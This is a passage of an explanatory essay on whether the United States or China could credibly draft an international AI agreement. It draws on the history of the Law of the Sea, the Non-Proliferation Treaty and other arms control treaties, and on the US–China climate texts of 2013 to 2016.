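# Whether the United States or China could credibly lead or co-draft an international AI agreement

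## What leading a treaty draft requires

An international AI agreement is a set of commitments between governments about how they and the companies under their laws will build, test or use artificial intelligence. Some government or official has to draft it, circulate it and guide it through revisions that may take years. The United States and China are the obvious candidates because they have the two strongest AI industries, and an agreement without them would leave out most of what it was meant to govern. It is much less clear whether either government, or the two together, could do the job credibly.

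The question became practical in 2026. In September Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments have different plans for the rest of the world. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). By then China had founded its own AI organization in Shanghai, and 29 states had signed the agreement establishing it in July (Xinhua, *29 countries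 sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Washington and Beijing have no binding AI agreement with each other.

A *drafter*, or lead state, is a government that writes the first full text of an agreement and steers its revision. It is *credible* if it can get other states to accept the text and is likely to keep its own promises under it. A government can easily meet only one of these conditions, for example if its drafts are popular abroad but its own parliament never approves them. *Third states* are governments that took no part in the writing but are asked to accept the result.

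### From first draft to binding law

Large treaties follow a fairly regular course, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows nearly all of it. More than 150 states negotiated it from 1973 to 1982, covering subjects from navigation to deep-seabed mining.

Large negotiations tend to open with too many drafts, because each delegation or bloc brings its own articles and no two sets match. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes how the delegates in Geneva in 1975 spent six weeks in deadlock and then turned to the chairmen of the three main committees. On 18 April the conference asked each chairman to write a single negotiating text, a document that all delegations amend instead of working from rival proposals, as its president noted in the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975). The terms published with the text said that it was only "a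 procedural device", so it was not binding, and delegations kept the right to submit amendments or new proposals. Two years and one revision later, the conference asked its president and the three chairmen to merge the parts into one composite text, according to the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10*.

Once a common text exists, delegations argue over particular words. UN negotiators usually put square brackets around any wording that a delegation refuses. In the clause "parties [shall] [should] report serious AI incidents", for example, the dispute is over whether to create a duty ("shall") or not ("should"). Negotiators measure progress by the brackets they remove. They then have to make the text match across languages, which is slow. The United Nations' *Report of the Chairman of the Drafting Committee* (1982) counts 293 meetings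 of language groups for this work on the Law of the Sea between 29 March and 30 April 1982.

Four legal steps remain. *Adoption* fixes the wording. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the states choose another rule, and many prefer consensus. *Signature* signals that a government means to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Through *ratification*, a signatory agrees to be bound, usually after some approval at home. States that did not sign can join later by *accession*. The treaty *enters into force* when enough states have ratified or acceded, and it binds only states that have done so.

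Years can pass between these steps, and a state can stop at any of them. The conference adopted the Law of the Sea convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. States began signing it that December, and it entered into force in 1994, but the United States has never joined.

### Why holding the pen gives power

The drafter's wording stays in the draft unless another delegation objects, proposes an alternative and finds allies for it. Most delegations are small, and no small delegation could do this for every article in the 1975 text, which had more than three hundred.

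Definitions matter even more than operative clauses. Suppose a draft AI treaty requires governments to report serious incidents, which the drafter has defined as those that cause deaths or large financial losses. Governments would not have to report an AI agent that escaped from a test environment but did no lasting damage. A government that wanted such escapes reported would have to reopen an article that others regarded as settled.

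The lack of records helps the drafter too. According to *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee*, the committee held no formal meetings during one session of the Law of the Sea conference. It worked through informal groups, which left no minutes. Without minutes, the latest draft becomes the main evidence of what delegations have agreed, and whoever wrote it has considerable say over what counts as agreement.

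Once negotiators agree on a treaty, a parliament can only approve or reject the whole text, because amending it would reopen the negotiation. A state that took no part in the negotiation has the same choice when it considers accession, and it never had the chance to object earlier.

A drafter's influence is still limited. In 1975 the delegates asked three committee chairmen, none of them American or Soviet, to write the text, and even then attached a disclaimer to it. A powerful state that writes the first draft must overcome the suspicion that the text favours it in places nobody has yet noticed, a suspicion that a neutral chairman largely escapes.

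### Three kinds of leadership

Leading a negotiation takes more than skill at drafting. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1991) distinguished structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership. Morton (2017) defines all three in *Political Leadership and Global Governance*. Structural leadership means turning material power into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leadership means setting the agenda, inventing options and finding ways to compensate those who would otherwise lose. Intellectual leadership means supplying the ideas that everyone else comes to use to understand the problem.

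In Morton's account of the Law of the Sea negotiations, different actors supplied the ideas, the deal-making and the power. Arvid Pardo, a diplomat from newly independent Malta, championed the idea that the deep seabed is the "common heritage of mankind", which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1970 and the convention includes. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, put together a package that hostile coalitions could all accept. The United States had the most structural power. Together with Italy, West Germany and the United Kingdom, it blocked proposals for compulsory technology transfer and the sharing of mining profits, which forced a late renegotiation of the seabed rules. Even so, it could not get a treaty that the Reagan administration would join.

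For AI, structural leadership would rest on advanced chips, computing power, models and access to markets, most of which the United States and China control. A lead state could offer these to governments that joined and withhold them from the rest. Entrepreneurial leadership would mean finding trades. For instance, countries without frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) might accept common testing rules in return for access to the models that pass. Intellectual leadership would mean supplying concepts that others adopt without pressure, such as definitions of a dangerous model, an incident and human control. Only structural leadership requires a large country, as Malta and Singapore show.

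Timing probably also matters. *Leadership and climate talks* (2013) describes how individuals with ideas and negotiating skill had the most room to exert influence while the climate agenda was still forming and few governments had taken positions. By the time of the negotiations that led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, ordinary bargaining between states was prominent. If AI follows the same course, a well-made concept can gain support on its merits early on, but growing attention from governments will shorten that period.

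Some scholars would not count structural leadership as leadership. Eckersley, in *Rethinking leadership*, argues that followers must consent to a purpose they see as shared, and that a state which gets its way through threats is dominating rather than leading. She cites a survey by Parker, Karlsson and Hjerpe of negotiators and observers at four UN climate conferences between 2008 and 2011. Perceived commitment to the common good mattered most for recognition as a leader, while the ability to supply resources and inducements came last among the four leadership types compared. This finding may have limited reach, because people who attend climate conferences may like to think that principle moves them more than money does, and recognizing a leader is different from signing its text. But it is relevant to how third states might receive a draft from Washington or Beijing. They will listen to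 a government with computing power, but they may still see its text as self-serving.

### Deals that must pass at home

A drafter also has to answer to people at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation as a *two-level game* in which a leader bargains both with foreign counterparts and with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. Putnam calls the set of all agreements that would win approval at home a *win-set*. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

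Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision that a deal needs in order to take effect. One example is the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. Another is the cooperation of labour unions, which a debtor government may fail to get after agreeing to austerity with the International Monetary Fund. The requirement is not limited to democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. AI companies could play much the same role as the unions. A government may promise that no model will go into use before certain tests, but company engineers run those tests, and the promise is worth little if the government has no law or other means to make them do it.

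Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In *voluntary defection*, a government could keep its word but chooses not to. In *involuntary defection*, it tries to keep its word but fails because people whose support it needs at home refuse. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of customs valuation known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. The cause hardly matters to the partner, since fear of involuntary defection can prevent a deal as surely as fear of cheating. A government that has changed its mind may also falsely blame its legislature.

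Domestic limits on what a government can agree to can, however, help it negotiate better terms. A negotiator who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject a further concession is hard to push. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to agree. But the same limits make a government's signature less reliable, and a lead state needs reliability more than most because it is asking others to accept its text.

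### Why lasting deals are hard to reach

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must settle on the terms of an agreement before they face the problem of enforcing it. Almost any agreement could take many forms, and states rank those forms differently. Fearon models cooperation as a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase, in which each side is tempted to cheat and the threat of retaliation restrains it.

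The phases interact in an awkward way. Retaliation restrains a government only if it cares about the future, so a long horizon helps enforcement. A long horizon also raises the value of good terms, which gives each side a reason to hold out. Suppose a state would gain 6 units a year from its preferred version of a deal and 4 from its rival's version. Each year without a deal costs it at least the 4 it could have had. If the deal will last two years, winning the better terms is worth 4 in total, and a single year's delay uses that up. If the deal will last twenty years, the better terms are worth 40, and the state could wait several years and still come out ahead. (This leaves out discounting, which shrinks the later years but does not change the direction of the result.)

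The Uruguay Round of trade talks fits the pattern. The United States and the European Community let three deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies, and Fearon argues that they held out because both expected the result to bind them. He interprets the early arms race similarly. In a memo of June 1955, US secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was in no hurry to settle because he expected better terms later. Fearon cautions against reading too much into such cases, because governments that expect cheating to ruin any deal may never start serious talks. A study of the talks that did take place will therefore understate the enforcement problem.

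Trump's reasoning in September 2026 was similar to Dulles's. He said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, The Straits Times reported. A government that believes it is ahead and that its lead will grow has reason to postpone even an agreement it would eventually like. Fearon's argument also suggests that modest AI agreements should be easier to reach than ambitious ones. A list of tests for current models may be out of date within a year or two, so the two countries would have little reason to hold out over its exact terms. A rule about who may build the most capable systems could settle the balance of power between them for decades, so both would bargain hard over its wording.

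### Four tests of a credible drafter

These arguments yield four questions to ask about any government that offers to lead.

1. *Does the state want an agreement?* Governments also publish proposals for show. Fearon notes that Dulles cared more about winning the propaganda battle over arms control than about reaching agreements. A concession is better evidence than a proposal, because it costs something.
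2. *Can it bind itself and its companies?* This is Putnam's problem of delivery. It takes in the approval a text needs at home, the chance that a later government will drop it, and the legal means to make private firms comply.
3. *Will its rival accept its text?* The draft has to fall inside the other side's win-set, and the rival must think these terms better than those it could get by waiting. It must also have some way to check compliance.
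4. *Will third states accept it?* Here structural power helps least on its own. Governments that had no hand in the text need to see a purpose they share and something in it for themselves.

A feature that helps a draft on one test may hurt it on another. Generous terms on access to technology could attract dozens of third states but keep the treaty from passing the US Senate. Two rivals may find a narrow, secret agreement easiest to reach, but it would give other states little reason to join. And the state with the most influence over others may be the least willing to commit to written terms if it expects its lead to grow.

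## The Cold War: US–Soviet drafts that became treaties for many states

Between 1963 and 1993, most of the world's governments joined arms control treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union had written together or prepared between themselves. For much of that time the two countries had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, so rivalry alone does not stop two states from drafting treaties for others. The best-documented case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Declassified American, Mexican and French papers show who wrote its clauses, who objected and what the objections achieved.

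### Two drafts and the German question

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva gave the United States and the Soviet Union a convenient place to work. It had five members from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight from neither bloc, and the American and Soviet delegates were its permanent co-chairmen. France never took up its seat, and China was not a member.

The co-chairmen submitted rival drafts, the United States in August 1965 and the Soviet Union in September. Both barred nuclear states from handing nuclear weapons to others, but they differed over West Germany. The United States was discussing with its allies a "multilateral force", a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO members, including West Germany, would own and crew together. The American draft therefore banned only transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which would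 have allowed the fleet. The Soviet draft denied non-nuclear states any share in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons, even inside an alliance.

ACDA (2025), a once-confidential history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes how the agency's director, William Foster, tried to change Washington's priorities. In 1965 he warned that agreement on the fleet might take up to two years and that the United States could end up with neither a fleet nor a treaty. Other departments still insisted on protecting the fleet. Foster and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, settled on a ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" only after the allies had lost interest in the fleet.

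That wording left open what NATO could still do. The United States gave its allies written interpretations, including one that said a future federal Europe could inherit a member state's nuclear status. Foster warned Roshchin that Soviet opposition to these interpretations would create very serious problems. Roshchin answered only that unilateral interpretations did not bind the Soviet Union. ACDA concluded that an outright Soviet rejection would have wrecked the treaty, so its two central articles depended on Soviet silence about the US interpretations.

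### The missing article

The hardest article to negotiate was the third, on *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material from power stations to bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to do the inspecting. Six West European states already had their own inspectors under a treaty organization called Euratom, and Moscow said this amounted to allies inspecting one another. The Euratom states feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that France, a nuclear state exempt from the new inspections, would gain a commercial advantage. Dropping the article was also risky, because many US senators wanted compulsory inspections and might have rejected a treaty without them.

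The two delegations agreed to recommend leaving Article III blank so the committee could keep discussing it, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 96 from rg 0383 ud-wx-1343-q container 2* (2023). On 10 August 1967, Roshchin offered to submit the rest of the draft jointly if Washington accepted two or three small changes, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversations* (1967). Moscow then declined to make it a joint document, and on 24 August the two governments submitted separate, identical drafts. Separate drafts probably suited the Soviet Union, which China was already accusing of colluding with the Americans.

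A week later, Roshchin proposed a way to fill the gap. His text, reproduced in U.S. Department of State (2018), allowed non-nuclear states to make inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The phrase did not mention Euratom, but both co-chairmen understood that it let Euratom negotiate for its members. West Germany objected that Euratom was a supranational body rather than a group of states acting together. Italy objected to the two-year deadline for reaching an agreement with the IAEA, after which it expected the agency's inspections to apply automatically.

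Settling the matter took until January 1968, and America's allies caused much of the delay. They complained of unequal treatment, so President Lyndon Johnson offered to let IAEA inspectors into American nuclear plants that had no direct national security significance. The Dutch suggested that the United States and Euratom write a joint draft, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, and his arms control agency thought that adding authors might wreck the talks. By December most allies could accept an American text of 2 November. Roshchin also accepted it, on condition that an American official publicly repeat that any safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA would be IAEA safeguards. On 18 January the co-chairmen submitted complete drafts, which were again separate but identical.

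### What other governments changed

The August 1967 draft had a preamble and eight articles, and the final treaty has eleven. The three extra articles, on peaceful nuclear explosions, disarmament and regional nuclear-free zones, grew largely out of Mexican proposals. According to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, Mexico wanted to move the nuclear powers' promises from the preamble, where they were statements of intention, into the body of the treaty.

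The disarmament article, the best known of the three, commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the nuclear arms race. Sweden later got an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament added. India, Burma and Romania had wanted the treaty to require specific steps, such as a halt to weapons production. The co-chairmen refused, so the article requires the parties to negotiate but not to reach a result.

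Non-nuclear states had more success changing the treaty's duration and review terms. Washington and Moscow had both wanted unlimited duration, but Italy, West Germany and Japan objected. The compromise was a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue. Sweden secured a provision allowing a majority of members to call a review conference every five years. The co-chairmen also dropped a clause that could have bound states to amendments they had not ratified, although each nuclear-weapon party kept a veto over any amendment.

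The US and Soviet co-chairmen would not reopen the basic ban. Brazil and India wanted non-nuclear states to be free to develop nuclear explosives for canals and other civil works. Both co-chairmen replied that such devices were indistinguishable from bombs. Sweden asked for inspections to extend gradually to the nuclear powers' civilian plants, and the co-chairmen quietly shelved the idea. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) wanted guarantees for states that gave up nuclear weapons. It got a separate Security Council resolution that, in the assessment of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter.

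### The vote of June 1968

The Geneva committee could endorse the treaty only if all its members agreed, as Roshchin acknowledged in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The co-chairmen therefore annexed the draft to the committee's report and took it to the UN General Assembly. They hurried because a conference of non-nuclear states was due in August, and Washington expected it to make demands that neither power would accept.

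Few governments had committed themselves when the Assembly met in April. On 13 May the American and Soviet delegations counted only 60 to 80 likely votes among the 124 members. They decided to look for "cosmetic changes", ACDA's term for changes that would win votes without affecting the substance.

Mexico was already proposing amendments. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968), its president had told the delegation to amend the text in ways that would widen support. In *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968), García Robles recalled telling both powers at the start that Mexico would vote for the treaty even if they changed nothing. Mexico thereby gave up the threat of withholding its vote, but it became hard to accuse of sabotage. Washington still worried that considering any amendment would "open (the) floodgates",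 and a Chilean delegate complained that the Americans were arguing from authority.

The Latin American states made six proposals, and by 31 May the co-chairmen had adopted two almost word for word and three in part. García Robles thought the most important was a rewritten article under which non-nuclear states could obtain the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions through an international body. The resolution before the Assembly was also changed to "commend" the treaty instead of "endorsing" it, as the Finnish delegate explained in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968). At the same meeting, Sudan's delegate listed the text's faults but backed it anyway, fearing that a delay might leave the world with no treaty.

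On 12 June the Assembly approved the resolution by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and France, India, Brazil and Argentina were among those that abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). (The vote for "China" was a yes, but the government in Taipei cast it, since Beijing had no UN seat until 1971.)

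García Robles credited the amendments with at least twenty votes. But French diplomats, in a report published by the Wilson Center, called the concessions "more apparent than real" and said they served as a pretext for delegations under intense American and Soviet pressure. Both accounts may be right, because a small concession can give a government a respectable reason to yield. The peaceful-explosions article proved worthless, since no country ever received such a service under it. The 25-year clause mattered more because it forced the nuclear powers to argue for the treaty again in 1995, when the members extended it indefinitely.

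A yes vote also did not commit a state to joining the treaty. Sweden, Pakistan, Indonesia and several others said so explicitly, and Pakistan has never joined. Washington sent experts to hesitant states and gave them assurances one country at a time. It gave Japan an official definition of a nuclear explosive device and told Italy that the treaty did not cover nuclear engines for warships. It told Australia that stockpiling nuclear material under safeguards would be legal, but building a prototype bomb would not. A "hard-sell" approach to India failed. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the nuclear option open because of China and Pakistan, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* documents. American officials expected India to sign once it was isolated, but it still has not joined.

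Sixty-two states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. The US Senate consented to ratification the following March by 83 votes to 15 (*The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017), and the treaty entered into force in 1970. It had 97 parties by the end of 1975 and 141 by the end of 1990, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020).

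### Why China and France waited until 1992

The NPT counts as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France had done so in 1960 and China in 1964. Either could have joined in 1968, kept its weapons and avoided compulsory inspections. On paper, the treaty offered them better terms than it gave nearly every country that signed.

Beijing objected to who had drafted the NPT and to what it took to be the treaty's purpose. It had already called the 1963 test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (*Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, 2009). Peking Radio said the test ban was meant "to bind China hand and foot", which the State Department denied (*Papers Past's U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*). Nine days after the 1968 vote, Peking Review (1968) published a commentary on the NPT titled "Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched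 by the United States and the Soviet Union".

*China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) attributes China's refusal to join the treaty to its opposition to the two powers' nuclear monopoly and its wish to stand with the Third World. Chinese officials also objected that the treaty contained no promise by nuclear states not to use their weapons against states without them (CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*). Principle was probably not China's only reason. The treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and American officials concluded in the 1980s that China was helping Pakistan do so.

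France also disliked rules made by the two superpowers, but it was less hostile to the resulting treaty. Its delegate told the General Assembly in 1968 that France would not sign but would behave like the states that did.

China's attitude softened in the 1980s. Zhan links its entry to its rising status after the Cold War, when arms control became a way of dealing with other major powers. France moved first, announcing in 1991 that it would sign. In August that year, Premier Li Peng said that China had decided to do so "in principle", as the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported. China acceded on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) calls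 the treaty a "cornerstone". China thus took 24 years to accept a text it had denounced as a fraud, and by then the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two drafters, had dissolved.

### Tests, germs and chemicals

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 reached other states as a finished text. American, British and Soviet negotiators completed it in Moscow in less than two weeks, working from a 1962 Western draft. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would need. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and it opened to all states on 8 August. About a hundred signed it unchanged within months. Many of them wanted an end to radioactive fallout and had no tests of their own to give up. The three drafting states went on testing underground, and each had a veto over amendments.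 When other parties called a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a complete ban, American opposition was enough to block the change. France and China never joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Biological Weapons Convention began with a British proposal in 1969 for a treaty on germ weapons that would have banned their use and let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons in the same treaty, then dropped this demand. On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate, identical drafts, as they had for the NPT. Their version banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but left out Britain's ban on use and its procedure for investigations. Non-aligned states obtained a firmer promise of further talks on chemical weapons. The General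 Assembly approved the convention by 110 votes to none, and it opened for signature in April 1972.

Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union weakened the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where both drafters had a veto. The United States had already given up its own programme and saw little military value in biological weapons, so it saw little risk in a ban it could not verify. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that hid a vast weapons programme and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role. Throughout these years,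 the Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. Other states could still see some value in the ban, and China joined in 1984 (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor), but one of the treaty's drafters was secretly breaking it on a large scale.

The United States and the Soviet Union arranged to check each other's chemical weapons before the multilateral treaty was finished. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their stocks and practise inspecting each other's sites. In June 1990 they signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. The agreement never entered into force, but it helped advance the wider negotiations in Geneva, where some forty governments had been working on a common text for years. Other states kept substantial control over that text. The two powers had wanted to keep about 500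 tons each for the convention's first years, until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Many governments objected to another treaty that would let some states keep weapons denied to others, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991. Adolf von Wagner of Germany chaired the negotiations that produced the final text in 1992. When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, 130 states signed within three days. It has a permanent inspectorate, which the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks.

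### A text that others copied

Some two-state agreements spread even though no other state could join them. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other at close range, and several collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required them to keep clear, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Each side had to warn of dangerous exercises several days ahead, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors, because each crew could see what the other ship was doing.

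It applied only to the armed forces of the two countries, so other states could not join it. Governments with the same problem negotiated their own versions. Britain signed one with the Soviet Union in 1986, West Germany did so in 1988, and France, Italy and Canada followed in 1989. Japan and South Korea made similar agreements with Russia in the 1990s.

The same ideas reached China less directly. In April 2014, at a meeting in Qingdao, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Australia had done much of the early drafting, and China had objected to a version in 2012. Like the 1972 agreement, the code sets out signals and advises ships not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at one another. However, it lacks the earlier agreement's legal force and does not cover the coast guards involved in many of the confrontations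 in the South China Sea. The model also spread slowly, with Britain's agreement coming 14 years after the original and the Pacific code 42 years after.

### Joint texts that went nowhere

In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint proposal in Geneva for a treaty against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Agreement looked easy because no country was known to have such weapons, so none would have to give anything up.

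Many delegations saw no point in banning radiological weapons, which did not exist, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still adding nuclear warheads. Sweden argued that an attack on a nuclear power station was a much likelier way of spreading radiation and wanted the treaty to prohibit it. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 strengthened this argument, but the United States and others considered such attacks a separate subject. The talks continued into the early 1990s without producing a treaty.

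The forum had also changed in 1979, when a new Committee on Disarmament, with forty seats and a rotating chairman, replaced the one that the United States and the Soviet Union had chaired together. France took its seat at once and China in 1980. Decisions required consensus, and a draft's sponsors could no longer decide which amendments went into the next version. This cannot be a full explanation, since the same forum later produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, though its members had written most of that text themselves and wanted the treaty.

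The second failure was an attempt to extend an existing treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. By 2007 Russia was complaining that its neighbours could build missiles that it could not. That October Russia and the United States called on all countries at the United Nations to discuss giving up such missiles, and in 2008 Russia circulated the outline of a wider treaty. No other country accepted the offer. China's missile force consisted largely of the banned types, and India, Pakistan and Iran had such missiles as well. The United States and Russia had set the terms twenty years earlier to suit a balance in Europe, and they offered these states nothing in exchange for giving up their missiles.

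### Comparing the cases

| Case | Joint text | Time to opening for signature | What third states changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | July 1963 (with Britain) | 2 weeks | Nothing | About 100 signatures within months; France and China stayed out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1967 | 10 months | Three new articles, regular reviews, a decision on renewal after 25 years | Nearly universal; India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out |
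| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1971 | 8 months | Firmer promise of talks on chemical weapons | Widely joined; large secret Soviet breach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | June 1990 (bilateral accord) | 2 years 7 months | Wrote much of the text; ended the plan to keep reserve stocks | Nearly universal, with inspectors |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | Never opened to others | Wrote their own versions | Copied from 1986; echoed in the voluntary code of 2014 |
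| Radiological weapons | July 1979 | Never opened | Sought a ban on attacks on nuclear plants | No treaty |
| Wider INF Treaty | October 2007 (joint appeal) | Never opened | Did not take up the proposal | No new members |

The three treaties that opened within a year required little of the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries could go on testing underground and keep their nuclear arsenals, and they gave up germ weapons that at least one of them had already renounced. Only the chemical convention made both destroy large stocks of a weapon they still had, and it took much longer. But requiring little of the two powers was not enough to attract other states, as the radiological proposal shows. Most governments feared fallout in 1963 and more nuclear-armed neighbours in 1968, and they accepted unequal terms because the treaties addressed those fears.

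These cases give too favourable a picture of joint drafting, because the table includes only cases in which the two powers agreed on something. In January 1966 President Johnson proposed seven arms control measures, including a complete test ban, an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons and a freeze on missiles and bombers. According to ACDA, only the NPT proved negotiable. The table also doesn't give a success rate for joint drafts, because it omits some of them, such as the treaties on seabed weapons (1971) and on the military use of environmental modification (1977), which also began as US–Soviet texts.

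Besides their weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union had the advantage of each leading an alliance. The Soviet Union could count on most of the Warsaw Pact, although Romania was still asking for major changes to the NPT in the spring of 1968 before it voted for the treaty and signed it. The United States could put pressure on NATO governments that depended on it for defence, but it still needed months to persuade its allies to accept a single article on inspections. China has no comparable bloc today, so it would have to find more of its support among governments that are free to refuse.

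## 2013 to 2016: US–China texts on climate and cyber theft

China came closer to having a bloc in the climate talks. It negotiated alongside the G77, a group of 133 developing countries, while the United States led the resistance to their demands. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, called the two countries "the big gorillas in charge of their own feuding camps" in Brookings' *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015). The two governments still wrote several short texts together on climate and one on commercial hacking between 2013 and 2016. None was a treaty, but each contributed to a larger negotiation or declaration. They are the closest precedents for a joint AI text because the same two governments wrote them.

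### From Sunnylands to the Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) for refrigerators and air conditioners because they do not damage the ozone layer, but many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, Micronesia proposed extending the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that had phased out the older ozone-destroying chemicals, to cover HFCs. China, India and other large developing countries objected that an ozone treaty had no authority over greenhouse gases (Yang, *Growing Apart*, 2023).

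China dropped this objection in June 2013, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands, an estate in California. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), Stern recalled starting on the text in Beijing with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, and continuing by phone for a couple of weeks. The result was one sentence, published in the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013), in which the two countries agreed to use the protocol's "expertise and institutions" to reduce HFCs. It set no dates or amounts and did not mention an amendment, although the United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing one for four years.

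The presidents agreed on the rest gradually. In September 2013 they backed a negotiating group under the protocol and listed an amendment last among its subjects, according to The White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013). In The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), they promised to work for an amendment by the end of that year, with an early date for developing countries to freeze their use of HFCs.

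The protocol's members adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. China and many others had agreed to measure their cuts against HFC use in 2020–22, but India held out for 2024–26, which would allow it more growth first. Dialogue Earth's *Coolants that warm earth on way out finally* reported that Secretary of State John Kerry met the Indian environment minister twice on the last day, and that the United States accepted two schedules for developing countries. China and most of the others had to freeze consumption by 2024 and cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India and nine other hot countries have until 2028 for the freeze and 2047 for a cut of 85 per cent. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 173 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment and that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023. The US Senate gave its consent in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, so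 at least one presidential understanding with China led to a treaty that two-thirds of senators would support.

### The 2014 targets and a six-word compromise

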